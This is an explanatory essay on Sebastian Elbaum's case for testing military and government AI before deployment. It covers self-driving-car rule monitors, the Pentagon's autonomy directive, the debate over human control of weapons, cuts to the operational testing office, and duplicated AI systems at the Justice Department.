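# Sebastian Elbaum's case for rigorous testing of military and government AI

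## Who is Sebastian Elbaum, and what does it mean to test an AI system?

Sebastian Elbaum is a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia who studies how to test software, especially the software in self-driving cars and other robots. Since 2024 he has also written about AI and national security for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argues that the Pentagon and US civilian agencies adopt AI faster than they can check it, and that they should build confidence in a system before they deploy it. He wants the government to test AI better and also to adopt it faster than it does now.

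According to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile *Sebastian Elbaum*, he cofounded and co-leads the university's Lab for Engineering Safe Software. The IEEE and the ACM, two professional bodies, made him a fellow for his work on analysing and testing "evolving and robotic systems". Evolving systems are those whose software keeps changing after its release. He also cofounded Drone Amplified, a company that develops payloads and applications for drones. In the autumn of 2024 he became the Council's first technologist in residence, and he is now its adjunct senior fellow for emerging computing technologies.

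Elbaum's own account of the residency, the University of Virginia's *My sabbatical at CFR*, covers ten months of work on autonomous weapons and the policies that govern them, language models in strategic decisions, and America's position in AI relative to other countries. He doesn't discuss testing in it, and the closest he comes is saying that governments should build human input and values into autonomous weapons before a war begins.

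Elbaum's case for testing is spread across several policy texts and a talk. The Council on Foreign Relations lists seven such texts between November 2024 and June 2026. He wrote two with Adam Segal, a memo on AI priorities for the next administration and the essay "What If China Wins the AI Race?"; two with Jonathan Panter, "AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control" and a 2025 wargame experiment on language models and escalation; one with Maximilian Hippold, a study of AI in the federal government; and one with Sebastian Mallaby, "The AI Trilemma". He wrote the latest, "The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away", alone. He gave his fullest explanation of how AI systems work and why they fail in a talk at the Council in November 2024.

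Engineers group the work of checking a system under the name test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and validation shows that it does what its users need. A system can meet its specification without meeting its users' needs. For example, a car may brake within the distance specified for dry roads and still be useless to a driver in a country with icy ones. Test coverage measures how much of a system's behaviour or operating conditions a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary programs, engineers often count the share of lines of code that the tests ran. A regression is the loss, after an update, of something the system previously did correctly. TEVV should produce assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

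### Why a learned component is harder to test

Elbaum told the audience of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that programmers used to write if-then rules, such as "if A happens, do B." A tester can read such a rule, work out which inputs lead down each branch, and write a test for each. To build a neural network, developers instead choose an architecture (the number and arrangement of artificial neurons) and collect examples labeled with the right answers. A program then repeatedly runs the examples through the network, compares each result with the right answer, and adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rules for recognizing a five, for example, so testers have no line-by-line specification to verify the network against.

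The fives come from Elbaum's example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 brightness values. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. Nearly all are meaningless speckle, but somebody has to decide which of the rest the network should handle and how many of those a test set needs.

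A member of the audience then pointed out that fives sometimes look like the letter S and asked how the network tells them apart. Elbaum answered that it can't, because its only possible answers are the ten digits. In the usual design, the network computes a score z for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the ten digits. The probabilities therefore add up to one whatever the picture shows. If the network is given an S, it will divide the probability among the ten digits and report the most probable one, quite possibly a five. Elbaum said that if letters were added to its training, the network might rate the same picture 51 percent a five and 49 percent an S. It would then pick the five and might still be wrong.

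The network could score almost perfectly on a test set of only digits, and the tests would never expose the fault because they contain no letters. Retraining on letters to fix it changes thousands of parameters together, so the network may now read some untidy fives as S that it used to read correctly. Testers would need to run the old tests again to find such a regression.

Large language models raise the same difficulties on a far greater scale. They have billions of parameters and produce text by estimating which word is likely to come next. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Elbaum said he had asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people work there and was told 457, which he thought too high. When he asked again from his phone, with typing errors, the answer was between 1,000 and 5,000. He said that models this general will have holes that users will find but that the company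 and the government's standards institute will miss. He added that engineers who build more software on top of such a model also have trouble tracing a failure to its source. These concessions are awkward for Elbaum, who wants confidence in a system established before it goes into service. The problem is greatest for general-purpose models, because a system with one narrow job gives testers fewer possibilities to check.

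### Checking a car against the driving code

Elbaum acknowledged in the talk that he researches how to make autonomous vehicles safe, not language models. His team has generated "millions of tests" for such vehicles, and he thinks some of the deployments he has seen were premature. The team's work gives a concrete idea of what he means by testing.

Road testing is a slow way to gather evidence that a self-driving car is safe. *Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025), which Elbaum co-wrote, cites an estimate that road tests would need to cover 11 billion miles to demonstrate human-level safety, as measured by deaths. All the autonomous vehicles registered in California drove 9 million miles in 2023, and at that rate the tests would take more than a thousand years. Fleets have grown since, but a developer who changes the software every few weeks can hardly repeat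 the tests after each change.

Engineers therefore want to know how much a given set of tests adds. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) proposed a coverage measure for this. It takes the sensor readings at a given moment, uses the vehicle's speed and dynamics to work out which part of the surroundings could affect it, and reduces that region to a simple geometric shape. Two tests that produce the same shapes probably exercise the same behaviour, so coverage rises only when a test produces new ones. In simulation, with two vehicles, the measure correlated strongly with the number of crashes the tests found, as a coverage measure should, though it cannot measure how many crashes the tests missed.

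A tester also needs to know what counts as a failure short of a crash. Traffic law can define these failures, but it refers to lanes, signs and right of way, while a car's cameras produce pixels. In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2024) connected the two by using scene graphs to represent the objects on the road and their relations. Each car, lane or stop sign is a node, and relations such as "is in", "controls" and "opposes" are links between nodes.

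Take the Virginia rule on stop signs. The method begins by building a scene graph for each moment of the drive. Short queries then turn the graph into statements that are either true or false. The statement *hasStop* is true if the car is in a lane that a stop sign controls; *isStopped* is true if its speed is practically zero. The researchers write the rule itself as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for how truths may change over time:

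G( (¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X( hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop) ) )

Here G means "at every moment from now on", X "at the next moment", and U "until". The formula requires that whenever a stop sign newly comes to control the car's lane, the sign must keep controlling that lane until the car has stopped or the recording ends. A program converts the formula into a machine with four states. Each new scene graph updates the machine's state, and the monitor reports a violation if the machine reaches the state that stands for a broken rule. The formula's makers admit that it is looser than the law, since it checks that the car stopped but not that it stopped at the line.

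Toledo and colleagues encoded nine Virginia rules like this. They tried several speed or time limits for three of them, which brought the total to fifteen monitors. They ran these on three top-ranked driving systems from a public competition in CARLA, a driving simulator, over ten routes each. Each monitor could record one violation per route, so a system could have at most 150. The best had 51 and the worst had 72. The three systems broke the stop-sign rule on 22 of their 30 combined runs.

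Verification can be no better than the specification behind it, and some of the recorded violations were not bad driving. One rule forbids a car to stop on a clear road, which the researchers had defined as a road with nothing within seven metres ahead. They judged nine of the 17 violations of that rule unjustifiable. In four others the car was waiting behind a vehicle slightly more than seven metres ahead, and in the last four a traffic light was just changing from red. Another rule requires cars to clear a junction in good time. One system broke it on eight routes when the limit was five seconds and on none when it was ten. The statute on following distance uses the phrase "reasonable and prudent", which somebody has to turn into numbers.

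The 2024 method also could not tell whether the vehicle too close to the car at one moment was the same one that was too close at the next, so an ordinary lane change could look like tailgating. Woodlief and colleagues added a way to track individual objects over time. They went through all 207 sections of Virginia's traffic chapter and found 114 that apply to autonomous vehicles. The new method can fully express 110 of these, up from 87. The remaining four, including the ban on reckless driving, are too vague to express as a formula. In 30 test runs, the same three driving systems failed 34 times to yield properly at an intersection, though nobody had designed them with these rules in mind.

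Both studies took their scene graphs straight from the simulator, which has the exact position of every object. A real car has to work out those positions from its sensors. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance* (2026). When the car's next command would break an applicable rule, their monitor makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the rule, rather than only reporting the violation. They tested it with perfect simulator data and with graphs built from camera images. CARLA's driving score rewards completing a route and deducts for infractions.

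| Driving system | No correction | Correction, perfect data | Correction, camera data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 76.9 | 87.2 | 80.0 |
| InterFuser | 59.4 | 69.7 | 60.1 |
| Pylot | 69.0 | 80.5 | 75.4 |

Most of the gains shrink with camera data, and InterFuser's nearly disappears. The scores also varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations above 20 points, and the paper gives significance tests only for the version with perfect data. On TCP, the camera version cut stop-sign infractions from 1.10 to 0.20 per route, while collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.10 to 0.22. The monitor enforced two stop-sign rules for TCP and had no rule about collisions. Toledo and colleagues also state that scenario tests during development can expose bad behaviour but cannot guarantee, or even estimate, how well a system will comply with a set of driving rules, a limit that bears on Elbaum's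 whole argument. They see monitoring after deployment as a way to catch what the tests miss.

Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues at McMaster University adapted the technique in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026). They used it to search 850 recordings of real driving for particular situations, so that developers can see which ones their data lack. The armed forces have an interest too. The Army Research Office and Lockheed Martin helped fund the 2026 paper, and the Air Force's research office helped fund Woodlief's thesis, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*.

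### How the Pentagon tests

The Pentagon has long divided testing into two kinds, developmental and operational. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the Air Force's version in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing, which is mostly verification, goes on throughout design and development. Engineers use it to find faults and check that a system meets its technical specifications and its contract. Operational testing, which is close to validation, comes afterwards. Representative personnel use the system under conditions as close as possible to combat to see whether it can accomplish its mission. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both is cleared for the field. Directive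 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for both kinds of testing.

The armed services run the operational tests themselves, which tempts them to be lenient with weapons they want. Congress therefore created a separate office in 1983 under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the Secretary of Defense. The office approves the test plans of major programmes, observes the tests, and sends its own assessment to the Secretary and to Congress. A major weapon may not go into full-rate production until the director has reported on it. The Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025.

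This sequence suits an aircraft, which changes slowly once it is built, but the National Academies committee concluded that it fails for AI. A deployed model will meet conditions that its training data did not contain, so its developers must keep monitoring it, retrain it when it behaves unexpectedly, and test each new version under both the old and the new conditions. The committee found that, as of 2023, the Air Force had no standard and repeatable process for developing, testing and sustaining AI, and one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

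## Why does he put testing before deployment ahead of human supervision in combat?

Elbaum thinks that having a soldier approve every strike gives little protection in a fast battle, so a weapon has to be made safe before anyone deploys it. Military writers call this kind of approval a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system can act without approval while a person watches and can step in.

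During his November 2024 talk, someone asked about using AI for rapid decisions, such as responding to an attack within a few minutes. Elbaum's answer dealt with decisions that must come within seconds. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that having a person make them would be impractical, and perhaps unethical too, since that person may be under great pressure. He admitted that this view was controversial. The next month he took it further in "AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control" (2024), his *Foreign Affairs* essay with Jonathan Panter. Put together, the talk and the essay give this argument:

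1. Some combat decisions leave only seconds to act (the talk).
2. People in combat are under severe stress, short of time and often cut off from their superiors, and the models are often too sophisticated for even the best-trained operators to supervise (the essay).
3. Every proposed use of autonomous weapons involves massive scale, with more data and speed than people can handle (the essay).
4. Human approval therefore cannot be what makes these weapons safe in wartime (both).
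5. People should do their part earlier, in the design of the system and in "the assurance that the system is correct before deployment" (the talk). Militaries should build trust in their models in peacetime, then let them work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts" (the essay).

Elbaum also has a strategic reason. In an account of the residency that he wrote for the University of Virginia, he says that a false belief in human control could put democracies at a disadvantage against less scrupulous enemies.

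The claim about scale looks stronger now than it did in 2024. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, also supports the claim that people supervise machines badly. She warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. She thinks that putting a person in front of the machine creates a false sense of security and can make accidents more likely. Her best example is the F/A-18 fighter. The Navy tells its pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

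A catapult launch is much the same every time, though, and no enemy is trying to confuse the computer. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which must decide under uncertainty. The catapult computer is close to an automated system, while the weapons that worry Elbaum are autonomous.

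There is also a gap between the fourth step and the fifth, because the fact that people supervise badly doesn't mean testing will do the job better. Suppose a weapon makes 300 independent decisions to attack in realistic trials and gets every one right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. The trials would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 1 percent. A force that made 10,000 such decisions in a war could still make about a hundred mistakes, even if the war resembled the trials. Scale makes human control harder, as Elbaum and Panter argue, but it also means testing has to meet a higher standard.

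The argument from speed applies to fewer decisions than the essay's conclusion does. A commander who decides in the morning which district a group of drones may search has hours to think. The word "excessive" allows for people to make some decisions like that, but it doesn't specify how many.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Elbaum complained in the talk about "some DOD directives of having a human in the loop", but Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the phrase was deliberately left out. The mistake is common, and he has heard it from senior defence officials. Some politicians do want such a rule. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) cites Representative Bill Foster's call for "a very strong human in the loop".

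The directive does require designers to give commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Horowitz takes the phrase to mean that an informed person decides on the use of force beforehand. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but if more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and the gun picks its own targets. A commander has authorized its use and an operator has chosen the mode, but nobody approves each burst. He also imagines a missile that uses AI to find its target after launch and can't be called back, so the human judgment again comes before the launch.

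Testing is a large part of the Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, together with training and doctrine, must give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that its failures will be few and limited. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. After the first operational tests, the services must test changes for regressions in critical safety features.

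Most weapons that select and attack targets on their own also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't lift the testing requirement, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests were adequate.

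Elbaum is therefore closer to official policy than he suggested, since the directive already places much of the human decision before the attack and relies heavily on testing. But it still requires operators to have training, an interface they can understand and clear procedures for switching the system's functions off. It also doesn't define "sufficient confidence" numerically, which is necessary if testing is to be the main safeguard. Instead, an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

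The policy is now under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have issued a new text by early December. In *Defining Autonomy*, the think tank CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that selects targets as well as the drones that strike them.

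The memorandum has competing aims. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises robust, controllable systems with clear lines of accountability. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes another aim, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Elbaum's argument does not support doing both, because he would give up supervision in combat only in return for better assurance beforehand. Congress may decide some of this itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version of the bill leaves more to the Pentagon.

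### Accountability and auditability

Kat Duffy, the Council fellow who chaired the talk, recalled an early conversation in which she and Elbaum used "accountability" to mean different things. She meant that somebody answers for a wrong, which involves asking who signed off on an attack and whether it was a war crime. He meant auditability, or whether investigators can trace what the system did. She said many policy people ask for a human in the loop because they want to know where human accountability lies. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, also cover the two ideas separately. Personnel remain responsible for developing and using AI under the "Responsible" principle, and the "Traceable" principle requires that relevant staff be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

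Assurance can do much to make a weapon auditable. Before deployment, testers can check that the weapon records what its sensors detected, how it classified the object and when it fired. Monitors like those Elbaum's team built for cars could also record which rule the weapon broke and when. The reason for a mistake is harder to determine. Elbaum showed his audience an AI-drawn map of Hawaii with volcanoes that don't exist, and conceded that researchers can't always explain how a model produces such errors.

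Testing may not settle who is accountable when a weapon kills the wrong people. Horowitz imagines an autonomous aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers, and holds that the commander would answer for its use of force. Suppose it shoots down an airliner. If the commander sent it into crowded civilian airspace that it had not been tested for, the test records would help to show that the commander was at fault, since the directive requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and certification. But if the commander stayed within the tested conditions, the commander relied on the officials who approved the aircraft, and they relied on testers who can point to a clean record, so all of them may have acted reasonably even though the passengers died.

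Assurance can help establish who was at fault, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for the deaths. Somebody has to assign that responsibility in advance. Kahn expects militaries to write rules for doing so, as they already do for ships that run aground and planes that crash. This seems workable, though a strict rule would sometimes punish an officer for a failure that no officer could have foreseen. Elbaum didn't claim in the talk that testing removes the need for such rules, and he didn't say who should bear the responsibility.

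In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini base the case for human control on duties under the laws of war, such as telling soldiers from civilians and keeping civilian harm proportionate, and also on respect for human dignity and the need to assign responsibility. Tests can measure how well a weapon tells a tank from a bus, but they do much less to address the objection that a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is.

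International standards also go beyond good testing. Under NATO's principles, "clear human responsibility shall apply", according to the Australian Army's site The Cove. A commander who answers for a weapon without approving each shot could satisfy that wording. The heads of the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross go further, calling for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation" in a joint statement quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). A weapon that has lost contact with its operators could hardly meet that standard, and lost communications are among the conditions Elbaum and Panter expect in war.

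### Missing context and the five-second window

An audience member at the talk objected that Elbaum was relying heavily on the people who prepare the training data. If no human takes part in rapid decisions, those people must foresee all the context a human would have supplied. Elbaum agreed that they carry a lot of responsibility. But he didn't believe that a human's grasp of the context would be an advantage over the machine's when a decision must be made within a second or a few seconds.

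That is a good answer about the second in which an operator must decide, but people also bring context to the decision. An operator who heard at breakfast that refugees were moving along a certain road still knows it when a column of vehicles appears there. A weapon can use the same news only if its designers foresaw that it would matter and gave the weapon a way to receive it. Learned systems are weak at handling what their designers didn't foresee, like the digit-reading network that had no way to answer "S".

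The objection is weaker where there is less context to miss. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well without weakening accountability. He finds it easier to imagine a system proving effective against enemy ships or planes than against individual people, whom it would have to identify as combatants. He thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest systems to build and test, because it could meet such a variety of situations and targets. Elbaum's argument is much more convincing for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea than for a machine that targets people in a city.

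Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, accepts much of Elbaum's diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. In an April 2026 paper, it argues that supervision by a human on the loop breaks down in realistic conditions, because automation bias and short decision times lead operators to approve whatever the system recommends. But it also points out that models fail unpredictably in conditions unlike their training data. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. Autonomy is therefore most useful in situations, such as a battle with jammed communications, where a mistake is most dangerous and nobody is there to catch it.

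ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon may use lethal force. Commanders in the field could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. That exemption covers the clearest case for Elbaum's argument, defence against an attack that leaves only seconds to respond. The remaining dispute is over other uses of force, especially attacks by large numbers of weapons.

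Elbaum spoke well before the proposal appeared, but his argument suggests two difficulties with it. First, an operator who spends five seconds on each target can decide on twelve a minute, so if a hundred drones each find a target in the same minute, at least nine operators must do nothing else. Second, the five seconds give the operator no new information. Someone who sees only the machine's label and a blurred picture may well approve whatever it recommends, as ARI itself fears. The rule would still do some good by making human approval the normal case and autonomous attack an exception that a commander must authorize.

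Besides the window, ARI wants developers to demonstrate a system's robustness and document its known failure modes before they win a contract, because the conditions for useful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Elbaum and the group agree on this. Testing also matters when a commander waives the window. If jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, the drone must hold its fire unless a commander has waived the window beforehand, and a commander who does so has little besides the test results to go on.

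## What gaps does he find in how the Pentagon and agencies adopt AI?

Test results help a commander only if they describe the version of the software that is running. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Elbaum writes that the Pentagon's testing "cannot match the breakneck cadence of modern AI updates". He thinks this creates an acute risk of behavioural drift, an unplanned change in how a system behaves as its model, data or surroundings change.

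He makes this claim in one sentence of an article mostly about how Chinese firms copy American models. He gives no example of a test that finished too late or an update that broke a military system. His one useful figure is that the leading companies release new models every four to six months.

Military testing has often taken much longer than AI companies take to release a new model. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. It first flew about a year after the Navy signed the contract in 2012, but the Navy cleared it for operations only in 2019, after six more years of development and assessment. At today's pace, AI companies would release 12 to 18 generations of models in those six years. Nobody would test a language model for that long, but even a three-month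 test would take at least half the time between releases.

The Pentagon's testers largely agree with Elbaum. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), they accept that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter them, and developers change the systems quickly, so testers struggle to generalize from the cases they have tried to the ones they haven't. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, evaluating continuously, and supplementing physical tests with mathematical methods of verification. But this first edition leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI models, which Elbaum is worried about, to later editions.

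A year later, in March 2026, the Pentagon was still looking for the tools. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for a system that could assess new models continuously "as they are released". According to Michael Peck of Defense News, the unit wanted a common test harness that would accept any company's model, simulate failing networks and launch automated attacks. It also wanted to measure whether people working with AI do better than either alone.

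The Pentagon has also been slow to change how it tests weapons. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on this testing, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly. GAO reports that the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a Democratic critic of Defense Secretary Hegseth.

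There is less evidence about drift itself. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of ten Pentagon components, each answering questions about one use of AI. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are a small sample, but without monitoring, staff may not notice drift until it has caused harm.

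The Pentagon also has more control over updates than Elbaum's sentence implies. He notes in the same article that it has agreements to run leading models on classified networks with no connection to the internet. A model there presumably stays the same until someone installs a new version, so the Pentagon could wait for the tests to finish and use an older model in the meantime. That would not prevent drift from other causes. For example, an unchanged model will do worse if an enemy starts using a new kind of decoy.

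Official policy discourages waiting, however. In the national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, the day Elbaum's article appeared, President Trump gave officials 120 days to revise procurement to bring in advanced models rapidly. He also asked for a plan that includes a dedicated AI test range, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Elbaum's own proposal would add to the testers' work, since he wants the Pentagon to keep refining its models with new battlefield data, and each refined model would need testing.

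### Cuts to the operational test office

Elbaum's article doesn't mention the largest recent change in Pentagon testing, Hegseth's cuts to the independent office that oversees operational tests. In a May 27 memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices and end contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

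Counts of the earlier staff differ. GAO found 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). At the time of the cut, Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the whole staff at 94. The office has since regained some posts. Team figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 civilian positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. These figures may be incomplete, because those for May 2025 add up to only 89.

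The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. For about two months they also lacked access to the central store of test data, because a contractor ran it. The office's list includes only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one fast-track route for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

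Outsiders can also see less of the results. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed all its public reports from its website.

The office's last two directors before the cuts criticized them in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). They want more automated testing but argue that few projects have shown it can reproduce real battle conditions. They warn that if the Pentagon dismisses its testers before the tools are reliable, it may end up with "neither people nor technology". GAO's auditors also concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, and unlike the former directors, they have no stake in defending the office.

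All this supports Elbaum's remark that the Pentagon is moving faster than its oversight can sustain. It is weaker evidence about updates to AI models, because the office oversees weapons programmes, and a language model that sorts intelligence reports might never appear on its list. The guidebook came out three months before the cuts, so Pentagon testers already considered the old methods inadequate when the office was much larger. Restoring the lost posts would help but would not solve the problem of pace.

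### Directives without enough people

At the November 2024 Council on Foreign Relations talk, someone asked Elbaum how the State Department and the National Security Council should bring AI into high-stakes work. He said directives can create a responsible-AI officer who writes a framework, but agencies lack people who know how to carry it out and "can put teeth to it". He cautioned that he had only two months' experience in policy.

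The best later evidence on the Pentagon is in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 14, 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs its "Responsible AI" programme, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the programme had filled only three of its ten authorized positions in February 2026, when the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI.

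The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it was building its own system of AI governance.

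The Pentagon agreed to define the council's role and to address the staff shortage. An older recommendation that the Pentagon fully define and identify its AI workforce was still open on GAO's website. Until the Pentagon does that, it can't say with much confidence how many skilled people it lacks.

Elbaum's observation that people with the right skills are in short supply therefore holds up well for the Pentagon. But the Pentagon has since chosen to employ fewer people, and Steckler reports that it lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. The empty posts may now be due as much to that decision as to difficulty finding experts.

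### Tracing a failure through several layers

In the talk, Elbaum compared systems built in layers on general models with apps built on Google Maps. Google Maps does a well-defined job, so app developers know roughly what to expect. Developers have no such certainty about a general language model, so he thinks failures in layered systems are hard to trace.

The military now uses such systems. The Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find targets, relied mainly on computer vision until its developers added frontier language models. According to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites, computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

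Suppose a layered system recommends an attack on an ambulance. The vision model may have labelled the ambulance a military truck, or the language model may have garbled a correct label when it wrote the summary. The software may have retrieved an out-of-date report about the road, or the operator may have misread the screen. Investigators can't tell which of these happened unless the system recorded what each part passed to the next.

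Testing has the same difficulty. If a system has four parts that are each right 98 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right about 92 percent of the time (0.98^4). Testing the whole system would reveal failures without showing where they began, while testing each part separately would miss failures that occur only when the parts work together. Schmidt and Guertin give an example of such a failure, in which a mission fails because a certain drone can't connect through a certain network under conditions nobody tried.

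According to the guidebook, inferring a whole system's behaviour from that of its components poses no special difficulty when programmers have written all the rules, but this assurance doesn't extend to machine learning. Elbaum's point is therefore sound engineering, though he described no accident in which investigators failed to find the faulty layer. Such searches would become harder if the Pentagon followed the advice in his 2026 article to connect its models into larger workflows.

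### Twelve licence-plate readers at the Justice Department

Elbaum's work on civilian agencies concerns duplication among AI systems. In *AI in the Federal Government*, a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations study, he and Maximilian Hippold examined the AI systems that the Justice Department had reported and found that 240 systems served only about 100 to 110 distinct uses. Almost 70 percent were confined to a single bureau, and fewer than 5 percent served the whole department.

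The Justice Department had 12 licence-plate readers and nine systems for transcribing audio and video. The FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and two other parts of the department each used different plate readers, which can make it harder to share what they find. An FBI analyst on a single case might need seven AI systems, three of them for facial recognition, and would often have to reformat data by hand to move it between them. Elbaum and Hippold point out that this reformatting wastes time and can introduce errors.

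Elbaum and Hippold criticize fragmentation and slow, separate purchasing, and they don't discuss testing. They want agencies to buy and deploy AI faster, keep refining it as new data arrive, and use it across whole workflows. The study is poor evidence that civilian agencies adopt AI faster than they can check it because, if anything, they portray an agency that adopts it too slowly and without a plan.

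Having twelve separate plate readers may still affect testing, though these points are inferences. Each reader needs its own tests and has to be tested again after an update. The FBI's reader could get a plate right while another bureau's got it wrong, and perhaps nobody would compare the results. With fewer systems, the same testers could examine each one more closely. But a plate reader is easy to test because it has one narrow job, and its mistakes mostly stay in one bureau. A single system that handled a case from start to finish would be harder to test and would bring back the problem of tracing failures.

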